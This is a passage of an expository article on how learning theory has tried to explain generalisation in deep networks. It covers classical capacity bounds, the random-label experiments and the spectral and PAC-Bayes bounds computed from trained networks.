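# From capacity bounds to local analysis: how deep learning theory has tried to explain generalisation

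## Generalisation and the classical bounds, 1971 to 2014

Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on data it was not trained on. Learning theory is the branch of statistics and computer science that tries to explain when this happens and prove guarantees about it. Its classical results, beginning with a 1971 paper, work well for simple models such as linear classifiers, but they give guarantees too weak to be useful for the large neural networks that came into wide use after 2012. From about 2016, many theorists therefore shifted their attention from everything a network could represent to the particular network that training finds.

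The standard setting is classification. Theorists assume that a fixed but unknown probability distribution generates pairs of an input x and a label y, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it. The training set consists of n pairs drawn independently from this distribution. A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which in a neural network are mostly the weights on the connections between simple computing units. Each setting of the parameters gives one function from inputs to labels, and the set of all these functions is the model's hypothesis class, H. Training error is the fraction of training examples the model gets wrong. Test error is its expected error rate on new data from the same distribution. Nobody can compute test error exactly, so practitioners estimate it on examples kept out of training.

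Training is a search for parameters with low training error. An error count moves in jumps, which makes it awkward to minimise, so practitioners replace it with a smooth loss that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. They then lower the average loss L by gradient descent. Each step moves the parameters θ a short way in the direction in which L falls fastest:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

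Here ∇L is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. A full pass over the data for every step would take too much computation, so people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates ∇L from a few random examples at a time.

### Two questions under one name

Researchers use "generalisation error" in two senses, which Hsu (2020) distinguishes in *Discussion on generalization and margins*. Some mean the test error itself, and others mean the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. People who use a model care about its test error, but the classical mathematics, as Hsu points out, is good at bounding the gap.

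The gap between training and test error can be small for a poor model and large for a good one. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture in a collection that is half cats and half dogs is wrong about half the time in both training and testing, so its gap is about zero, but it does no better than guessing. Now suppose that one label in ten is wrong at random, in both the training and test data. A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones (theorists call this interpolation), has a training error of zero, but no model can get below a test error of 10% on such labels. The gap is therefore at least ten percentage points even for the best possible interpolating model. Hsu describes a nearest-neighbour method that always fits its training data perfectly and whose test error still approaches the lowest achievable value as the data grow. Any correct bound on its gap has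 to stay at or above that value.

For a long time the distinction mattered little, because a bound on the gap delivered low test error almost for free. Suppose that training and test error differ by at most ε for every function in H at once, a property called uniform convergence. Let ĥ be the function in H with the lowest training error and h\* the one with the lowest test error. Then

test(ĥ) ≤ train(ĥ) + ε ≤ train(h\*) + ε ≤ test(h\*) + 2ε

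The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training error in the class. So if training finds this minimum, the test error is within 2ε of the lowest test error in the class. The same reasoning is still used. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) split a network's excess error into an approximation part (how good the best function in the class is), an optimisation part (how far training stops short of the minimum) and a statistical part, which they commonly bound by the largest deviation over the class.

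### Counting functions

It may seem odd that a guarantee about one trained model should have to cover every function the model might have become. The reason is selection. For a classifier fixed before anyone sees the data, training error is just an average of n independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, bounds the chance that it strays from its expected value:

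P(|train − test| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 50,000 examples, the chance of a discrepancy of one percentage point or more is below one in 10,000. But training chooses its function after seeing the data, because the function scores well on that data. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads or come close, and that result is no evidence that the coin is biased.

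The repair is to bound the chance that any function in the class has a misleading score. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a class of |H| functions that sum is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting it equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

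gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The bound depends on the class only through the logarithm of its size, so a much larger class raises it only slightly. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.010 for a class of a thousand functions and 0.013 for a class of a million. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets the logarithm as a description length, because specifying one member of H takes log₂|H| bits. On this reading the theorem is a version of Occam's razor, since a rule that is short to write down, compared with the number of examples it fits, is unlikely to have fitted them by luck.

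### VC dimension

A line in the plane has real-valued coefficients, so there are infinitely many lines and the finite-class bound is infinite too. Two Soviet mathematicians, Vapnik and Chervonenkis, found a way round this. They had the results in draft in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). The paper poses the problem as one in pure probability. The frequency of a single event in repeated trials converges to its probability, but many applications need to judge a whole class of events from one sample, and even in simple cases the frequencies need not converge uniformly across the class. In learning, each classifier corresponds to the event that it gets an example wrong.

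Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings. Two functions that assign the same labels to a finite set of points are interchangeable on those points. The growth function m(r) is the largest number of different labellings that a class of functions can produce on r points. Their first example is the class of rays on a line, each containing every point up to some a. Moving a to the right past r points adds them to the ray one at a time, so the class produces r + 1 of the 2ʳ possible labellings. They proved that either a class has m(r) = 2ʳ for every r, or its growth function is at most rᵏ + 1, where k is the smallest r for which m(r) is less than 2ʳ.

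The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For rays that extend to the left, it is 1, because any such ray that contains the right-hand of two points also contains the left-hand one. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points. In d dimensions, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of d + 1, the same as their number of parameters.

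To get from labellings to a bound, Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If some function's frequency on the first sample is more than ε away from the truth, then with probability at least one half (for n large enough) its frequencies on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. That comparison involves only 2n points. The union bound can therefore run over the m(2n) labellings of those points, of which there are finitely many, and the result is

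P(some gap > ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) e^(−ε²n/8)

When m grows only as a power of n, the exponential term outweighs it and the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. For the rays, with 50,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, the inequality puts the gap below about 0.05. Later work tightened the general result to a gap of order √(VC dimension / n). In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that a class is learnable for every distribution of the inputs if and only if its VC dimension is finite, which largely completed the worst-case theory.

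The number of parameters is only a rough guide to VC dimension. Zhao gives the example of the class of functions sign(sin(ax)), which has a single parameter a but an infinite VC dimension. When a is large enough, the wave can oscillate fast enough to match any pattern of labels on suitably placed points.

### Rademacher complexity and the margin

VC dimension depends on the most awkward arrangement of points that anyone could find, and real data may be nothing like that. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, developed a capacity measure (a number for the richness of a hypothesis class) that uses the data distribution. Take n inputs, give each a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the coin tosses. The Rademacher complexity is the average of that best agreement:

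R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where h takes the values +1 and −1. (Their own definition has an absolute value and a factor of 2, which change nothing essential.) A class with one function in it scores 0, since a fixed function agrees with coin tosses only by chance. A class that can produce every labelling of the inputs scores 1. The rays on two points fall in between. They can match three of the four possible sign patterns perfectly, and on the remaining one, minus then plus, the best they can manage is zero correlation, so R is 3/4. As points are added the rays do worse and worse at this game, and at 50,000 points R is down to about 0.007.

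With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For the rays this gives a gap of about 0.013, a quarter of the 1971 figure. Most of that gain comes from a tighter proof, since R for the rays is the same under any continuous distribution. In general, though, Bartlett and Mendelson showed that bounds of this kind are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better. The measure can in principle be estimated from a single sample, but this requires finding a maximum over H, which is hard to compute for any class of practical interest. Much of their paper consists of rules for bounding the complexity of a large class by that of the simpler pieces that make it up.

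The best advertisement for the classical theory was the support vector machine. This is a linear classifier, often in a space with a huge number of dimensions, where a VC dimension of d + 1 promises nothing. What rescues it is the margin, which is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the best wrong score on an example. For a linear rule with a weight vector of length one, that amounts to the distance between the example and the dividing boundary (up to a constant factor). Hsu credits Vapnik, in 1979, with the definition of the linear classifier that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, along with a theory of why it generalises. In the form given by Khodak (2025), in *Science of Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the bound is

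error ≤ 2/(ρ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

for a classifier that separates the training data with margin ρ, where the inputs have length at most one. The dimension has disappeared. With 50,000 examples and a margin of 0.1 the bound is below 0.1, whether the space has ten dimensions or ten million. Finding the maximum-margin classifier is also a well-understood optimisation problem, so the theory covers the algorithm as well as its output. Khodak's lecture goes on to ask whether one can hope for the same in deep learning.

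### The bounds applied to a deep network

Khodak's example is ResNet-110, an image classifier with 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters. It is trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The network can reach zero training error, and its test accuracy is 93.57%, so the true gap between training and test error is about 0.064. It has 34 parameters for every training example. A network like this is normally overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit the training set whatever its labels.

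A computer that stores each parameter in 32 bits can represent only finitely many such networks, so the finite-class bound applies directly. The description length is 1.7 million × 32 = 54.4 million bits, so ln|H| is 37.7 million. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives 377, and the square root of that is about 19.

So the theorem guarantees that the gap between the two error rates is at most 19. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the gap between them can't either. A bound that is weaker than what is already known is called vacuous. No choice of δ helps, because at 95% confidence ln(2/δ) contributes only 3.7 to a sum of 37.7 million. Getting the bound down to 0.1 would require either a network that can be described in about 1,440 bits, enough to store 45 parameters, or about 1.9 billion photographs for the existing network. A sharper theorem, for functions with zero training error, bounds test error by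 (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. It allows a description of about 7,200 bits for a bound of 0.1, but for the existing network it only bounds test error by 754.

The bounds can also rank two models in the wrong order. Khodak's second example, WideResNet-28-10, has 36.5 million parameters. Going from the smaller network to this one raises the finite-class bound from 19 to 90, while test error on the same data falls from 6.4% to 3.8%. This counts against a defence that Khodak lists among the ways theorists have coped, which is to not take the numbers literally but still prefer the model with the smaller capacity when two fit the data. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but this is the kind of choice the bounds would need to guide.

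VC dimension may be a better measure than a count of bits, which may be too crude. Researchers had been working out the VC dimension of neural networks since the late 1980s, and *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) nearly completed that work. For a network with W parameters and L layers whose units are simple on-off switches, the VC dimension grows as W log W, regardless of depth. Most modern image networks instead use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The largest VC dimension of a ReLU network of that size lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W.

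The proof of the lower limit shows where the factor L comes from. The binary digits of a single real-valued weight can store a whole list of labels. The first layer selects the right weight for the input, and the later layers read its digits, a block at a time, until they reach the one required. More layers can therefore read more digits. Gradient descent is unlikely to find anything like this construction when a network is trained on photographs, but a bound that holds for every function in the class has to allow for it. For a network of ResNet-110's size, the product WL is 187 million, before constants and logarithms, compared with 50,000 examples. As Zhao notes, VC bounds for networks only begin to be informative when there are at least about as many examples as parameters.

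Margin bounds were also hard to extend to deep networks. Zhao reproduces a bound, in the style of Peter Bartlett's 1998 work, that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. If the weights entering each hidden unit have absolute values summing to at most A, the capacity at a given margin grows as a constant multiple of A raised to the power L(L + 1), where L is the number of layers. This can be a real improvement for a shallow network with small weights, but at 110 layers the exponent is 12,210.

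Rademacher complexity fails for a more basic reason. Experiments with random labels later found that large networks can very nearly fit any labels on their training inputs. R(H) is then close to 1 by definition, and the bound becomes roughly that test error is at most training error plus one, which is always true.

These theorems are correct, but they are loose because they hold for every function the architecture can represent and every distribution of data. Tighter bounds have to use information about the data or about which functions training actually reaches.

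### The turn to local analysis

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, Ren (2025) writes that theory has since moved "from a global and macroscopic perspective to a more local and microscopic viewpoint" (section "More Local and More Microscopic"). The global perspective includes VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform convergence over the whole hypothesis space.

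Ren came to this view through his work on artificial languages that emerge between two communicating networks. In research published in 2020, he and his colleagues noticed that the networks learned structured, compositional languages faster than arbitrary ones. They first tried to explain this with VC dimension, but found that it could not capture the dynamics. VC dimension is a property of a class of functions, so it does not describe how a model changes during training. Ren then turned to how one training step on one example changes the model's output on another.

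"Local" has several meanings in this literature. It can mean local to the trained network, where researchers measure the size of the network's weights, its margins on the training examples or its distance from where training began, and use those numbers in a bound. A second body of work studies the curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, in particular its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, which describes how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from the solution. Ren's example is the hypothesis that flatness around the solution goes with good generalisation. Earlier work studied the overall shape of the loss, such as how many bad local minima it has.

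Locality in time means studying single updates or short stretches of training, whereas classical analyses concern where training eventually converges. Locality between examples means studying pairs of examples instead of the average over a dataset, such as how training on one picture of a 4 changes the model's prediction for a particular picture of a 9. Some tools are local in more than one of these senses. The neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs using the network's parameter gradients, relies on a linear approximation around the current parameters and also relates pairs of examples.

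Ren's account is slightly oversimplified in places. He counts the norm-based and margin-based bounds of 2017 as local because they use quantities such as the network's sensitivity near the training points. Those quantities come from the trained network, but many of the proofs still rely on uniform convergence over a class of networks with limited norms. Local analysis also has a drawback, which Ren acknowledges. He contrasts "math-like" theory, which aims at guarantees, with "physics-like" theory, which aims at approximate models that predict what networks do, and places his own work nearer the second. Even a loose classical bound is a statement about unseen data, but someone who wants to explain test error with the curvature of the training loss at a solution has to show separately how the two are related.

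Capacity theory had its own sense of "local" well before deep learning. In *Localized Rademacher Complexities*, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2002) derived error bounds from averages over only part of a class, in practice the functions that already have small error. Work on whole classes has continued. Jiao and colleagues devote a chapter of their 2026 review to overparameterised networks, where they limit the norms of the weights instead of their number and allow any width. That analysis assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss. Their guarantee that also covers the training algorithm is for a special architecture of parallel subnetworks, trained by a form of gradient descent that projects the parameters back into a permitted region.

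## Networks that fit random labels, 2014 to 2017

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. They trained to convergence and did nothing to discourage overfitting. On MNIST, 32 hidden units (about 3,500 weights) were enough to fit all 50,000 training examples. Test error kept falling as more units were added, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the examples. The classical account, in which the number of parameters determines how well a network generalises, predicts that test error will rise, because the extra units can't improve the fit and only enlarge the class of functions the network can represent.

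To rule out the possibility that larger networks did better only because they could represent the true labelling more accurately, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with 4 hidden units (16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label in the dataset with that network's prediction. A network that small could then represent the labelling exactly, yet test error still fell as they added hidden units beyond the number needed for zero training error, even after they changed 5% of the labels at random. They concluded that something other than network size was limiting capacity, and suggested that training favoured solutions with small weights.

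### The randomisation test

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces awareness of the problem back to 1996, but credits a later experiment with sharpening it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks twice, once on the real data and once on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane" throughout training. Because the random labels were unrelated to the pictures, nothing a network learned from them could help it on new data. Zhang and colleagues expected training to fail or slow down substantially.

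On CIFAR-10 they used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks that connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. They also tried Inception without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. These are the results with no regularisation, meaning none of the usual measures against overfitting:

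| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

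Random guessing would get 10% of the labels right. The 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits, so to fit them the networks had to store roughly one bit for every seven to ten parameters.

Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate or any other setting for the random labels, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, gives the factor as 1.5 to 3.5. A reader asked what the result would have looked like if VC dimension had been the right theory, and the author replied that random labels would have taken perhaps 100 times as many steps, or the networks would have failed to fit them at all.

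Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the images. They rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, then rearranged each image differently, and finally replaced the images with Gaussian noise. Convolutional networks are built to exploit the arrangement of neighbouring pixels, but they fitted the training set every time. They began to fit the noise images sooner than they began to fit real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

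Networks trained on partly randomised labels still fitted the training set perfectly, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. So they learned whatever pattern remained while memorising the random labels.

The last test used ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A larger network, Inception V3, fitted 95.20% of the random labels, again without tuning. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

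### Regularisation

A defender of capacity theory could reply that practitioners don't use the whole class. They add weight decay, which penalises large weights, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also use data augmentation, which feeds the network cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images. These measures might restrict training to a much smaller set of functions.

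Zhang and colleagues trained networks on true labels with and without regularisation. Inception scored 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test set with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% without either. Accuracy fell further on ImageNet, from 77.84% with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay to 59.80% with none of them, though augmentation alone gave 72.95%. So regularisation helps, sometimes a lot, but a network without it still does far better than guessing.

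Weight decay stopped only AlexNet from fitting random labels on the CIFAR-10 training set. Inception reached 99.93% training accuracy with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, after longer training. On ImageNet, it fitted 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay. At their usual strengths, these regularisers mostly do not prevent a network from memorising random labels.

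### Any labels with 2n + d weights

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any labels. For any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs. Its formula is

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

where the vector a has d entries and there are n thresholds bⱼ and n output weights wⱼ.

The inner product a·x turns each input into a single number. Since the inputs are distinct, some choice of a gives them n different numbers, which we can put in increasing order. We then place one threshold just below each number. The first input's number exceeds only the first threshold, so that input activates only the first hidden unit, and we can choose w₁ to give the right output. The second input activates the first two units. With w₁ fixed, we can choose w₂ to give the right output for that input, and so on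 up to the last input.

Suppose three inputs give the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The first equation is 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second is 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, which gives w₂ = −6, and the third gives w₃ = 10. The result is a zigzag line through the three points.

For CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours as in the experiments, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network Zhang and colleagues trained. The evidence that ordinary training can memorise comes from the experiments, because the theorem does not imply that gradient descent would find these weights.

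### What the experiment rules out

Suppose a theorem guarantees that, for any distribution of data, the generalisation gap is at most B with high probability, where B depends only on the hypothesis class, the training algorithm and the number of examples.

The same B must also hold for photographs with random labels, because they are a distribution of data, and the class, the algorithm and the number of examples haven't changed. Inception's training error on them is zero and its test error is about 90%, so B must be at least about 0.9. With true labels the network's actual gap is 0.14, but the theorem still can't guarantee a gap below about 0.9.

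Counting only the functions that training can reach, instead of all those the network can represent, does not help explain generalisation. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines a training method's effective capacity as the set of functions it can reach on some dataset. This smaller set still includes the networks that memorise random labels, because the dataset can be a randomly labelled one.

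The argument covers VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. It also covers uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much replacing one training example can change the trained model, because it too depends only on the algorithm. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) restate the lesson by asking what we can learn about test performance from training performance, where the answer could be "nothing at all".

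Zhang and colleagues also concluded that whatever makes these networks easy to train can't be what makes them generalise, because gradient descent reaches a low training loss almost as easily on random labels, where generalisation is impossible.

### What it leaves open

The experiment does not contradict the classical theorems, which prove that small capacity is enough for a small generalisation gap. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) point out in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that this does not make small capacity necessary. Other theorems prove that large classes can fail, but they concern only the worst possible distribution. Once the trained function, the training set and the distribution are fixed, the gap is fixed too, whatever other functions the class contains.

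Linear models can memorise random labels too. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that a linear model with more features than examples can fit any labels, under mild conditions on the data. If some linear rule gives the true labels, the same model also has solutions with arbitrarily small training and test error, including some with arbitrarily large weights. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that logistic regression, a linear classifier, memorises random labels on MNIST images. With weak regularisation, its average margin on the training examples was about 50% larger for the true labels than for random ones. The margin is a property of the trained classifier, so a bound that uses it can take different values for true and random labels.

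Non-uniform learning escapes the argument as well. The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all the functions in the class. Theorists can instead give each function h a share P(h)δ, where the weights P(h) are chosen before seeing the data and add up to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

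Setting P(h) to 2 to the power of minus the number of bits needed to describe h, for instance, gives simple functions large weights. Random labels can't be compressed, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them needs about 166,000 bits to describe. Its bound is above 1, which is correct because no useful guarantee is possible in this case. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description and therefore a smaller bound, even though the function class is the same.

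This predates 2016. A commenter on the LessWrong retrospective notes that a standard 2014 textbook covers both non-uniform learning and PAC-Bayes, a related approach that applies to distributions over networks. The retrospective's sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, accepts that bounds based on the trained network's weights, margin or compressibility were still possible.

### Patterns before noise

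Networks can memorise, but they do not necessarily do so on real data. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences between training on real data and training on noise. In one experiment they trained a network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If a network learned every example by rote, all the examples should be about equally hard. Many real examples were almost always classified correctly or almost always misclassified, while the error rates for noise images varied about as much as chance would produce.

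In another experiment they randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then declined as the network fitted the noise. To track the learned function's complexity, they counted the images for which a tiny change in the pixels alters the network's prediction. A higher count indicates denser class boundaries among the data. The count rose during training, and did so sharply once the network began fitting the random labels.

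Arpit and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that capacity can't explain why the networks generalise, but give regularisation a larger role. In their experiments, dropout considerably slowed the fitting of random labels but had little effect on accuracy on real data. They also found that noisy MNIST data required larger networks, and suggest that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the rest of the data.

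They describe the order in which networks learn, but say it remains unclear why training finds solutions that generalise. They recommend looking for a notion of capacity that depends on the data. The line between learning and memorising is also less sharp than the experiments may suggest. According to *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), later work found that networks trained on random labels still learn some features that help with the true labels, and researchers disagree about which parts of a network memorise.

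### The 2021 reassessment

Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 with a survey of later work and "still" added to the title. They proposed computing any candidate measure of generalisation on both the natural and the randomised data, because a measure that comes out the same on both can't be a good one.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson accepts this test and argues that non-uniform and PAC-Bayes bounds had always passed it. He complains that the 2021 version gives PAC-Bayes one sentence, describing it as a setting where the algorithm outputs a distribution over parameters, although such bounds can also cover a single trained network. He also cites an experiment from *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), in which he and Izmailov trained a deep network and a Gaussian process, a much older kind of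 model, on CIFAR-10 images with increasing numbers of random labels. For both models, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under the model's prior assumptions, fell as the noise increased.

Wilson is right that suitable theory existed, but whether a bound passes the test depends on how compactly someone can describe the trained network. Counting 32 bits per parameter, which gave ResNet-110 its bound of 19, produces the same total for true and random labels, so a non-uniform bound based on that count is vacuous in both cases.

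## Bounds computed from the trained network, 2017 to 2019

Theorists first responded to the random-label experiments by keeping the classical kind of guarantee but letting it depend on the trained weights.

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky started from the margin, which had worked well for support vector machines. In a deep network, multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction. A bound based on the raw margin would therefore shrink tenfold while the test error stayed the same. A valid bound has to normalise the margin, as Nagarajan explains in his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). Bartlett and colleagues divide it by a measure of how much the network can amplify differences between inputs.

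### The spectral bound

Take a network of L layers with ReLU units and weight matrices A₁ to A_L. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B·R / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n) )

where B is the typical length of an input (its root mean square), Õ hides constants and logarithms, and R is the spectral complexity:

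R = ‖A₁‖ × ‖A₂‖ × … × ‖A_L‖ × ( Σᵢ (dᵢ / ‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The product of norms is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If two inputs are a distance ε apart, they are at most ‖A₁‖ε apart after the first weight matrix. The ReLU units cannot increase that distance, the second matrix can multiply it by at most ‖A₂‖, and so on through the remaining layers.

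The second factor measures how far the weights are from a set of reference matrices, M₁ to M_L, which the theorist must fix before seeing the data. In layer i, each unit's incoming weights differ from the reference weights by some vector, and dᵢ is the sum of the lengths of these vectors. Bartlett and colleagues use zero matrices for AlexNet. For a residual network, whose layers add corrections to their inputs, they suggest the identity matrix. If the ratio dᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖ is the same for every layer, this factor grows only as L^(3/2).

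Raising γ reduces the complexity term but counts more training examples as errors. Since the bound holds for every γ at once, the best value can be chosen after training. The complexity term falls as 1/√n if the norms stay the same, but in later experiments the norms grew with n fast enough to make the whole bound rise.

The main weakness is the product of spectral norms. Consider a 20-layer network with two inputs and two units in each layer. The odd layers double the first number and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers cancels out, so the network returns any pair of positive numbers unchanged, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. But every layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product doubles with each layer and reaches about a million after 20. With zero reference matrices, the second factor is about 112. For 50,000 inputs of length one and a margin of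 0.5, the complexity term is then about a million, before constants and logarithms.

The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that each layer stretches most the direction that the previous layer stretched most. A bound for the whole class cannot simply drop that assumption, because some networks in the class do line up their layers this way. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks whose product of norms is at most r grows at least in proportion to r.

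The spectral complexity was more useful for comparisons. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet without regularisation on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. The product of norms closely followed the generalisation gap during training, whereas the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but after normalisation those for random labels were clearly smaller. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST, an easy dataset, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which divides the same kind of photographs into 100 categories, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the unregularised network also had a large test error.

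### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

Non-uniform bounds include a penalty of ln(1/P(h)) for a trained function h, where P(h) is a probability assigned to h in advance. For networks with real-valued weights, this penalty is infinite under a continuous distribution, which gives any single setting of the weights a probability of zero. The PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, avoids this problem by bounding the error of a randomised network, one that draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction.

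The theorem uses two distributions over weights. The prior, P, must not depend on the training data. The posterior, Q, can depend on them in any way, and despite the name it need not come from Bayes's rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

test(Q) ≤ train(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

Here train(Q) and test(Q) are the average errors of networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are unlikely under P. If there are only finitely many functions and Q puts all its probability on one of them, h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same term as before.

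Suppose that P is a Gaussian distribution centred on w₀ and Q is one centred on the trained weights w, both with variance σ² for every weight. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ²

The penalty depends on the distance from w₀ and the tolerance to noise, but not directly on the number of weights. If a network can tolerate twice as much noise in its weights, the penalty is a quarter as large.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, used the theorem to derive a spectral bound by a different route. They first limited how much noise in the weights can change the output of an L-layer network. If the noise matrix Uᵢ in each layer is small enough (‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Aᵢ‖/L), the output changes by at most

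e·B × ‖A₁‖ × … × ‖A_L‖ × Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Aᵢ‖

for any input of length up to B. They then chose σ so that, at least half the time, the noise changes every output by less than a quarter of the margin γ. Noise this small cannot reverse a prediction that has a margin of γ, which lets them turn the guarantee for the randomised network into one for the trained network itself. With a prior centred on zero, the complexity term is

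Õ( (B·L·√h / (γ√n)) × ‖A₁‖ × … × ‖A_L‖ × √(Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_F² / ‖Aᵢ‖²) )

where h is the width of the layers and ‖Aᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The product of norms returns because it limits the amount of noise the proof can allow, and less noise means a larger divergence.

Neyshabur and colleagues' proof is shorter, but their bound is never better than the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound, as both groups acknowledge. Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their bound with the VC bound in the most favourable case, where the product of norms divided by the margin is about one. Even then, it is better than the VC bound only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as many similar units, and not if the weights are unstructured and random.

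### A bound below one

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) numerically minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. Langford and Caruana had done something similar in 2001 for networks with two hidden units, measuring how far each weight could move before training error rose by about one percentage point. Their method doesn't work for a large network, where most weights have almost no effect on their own.

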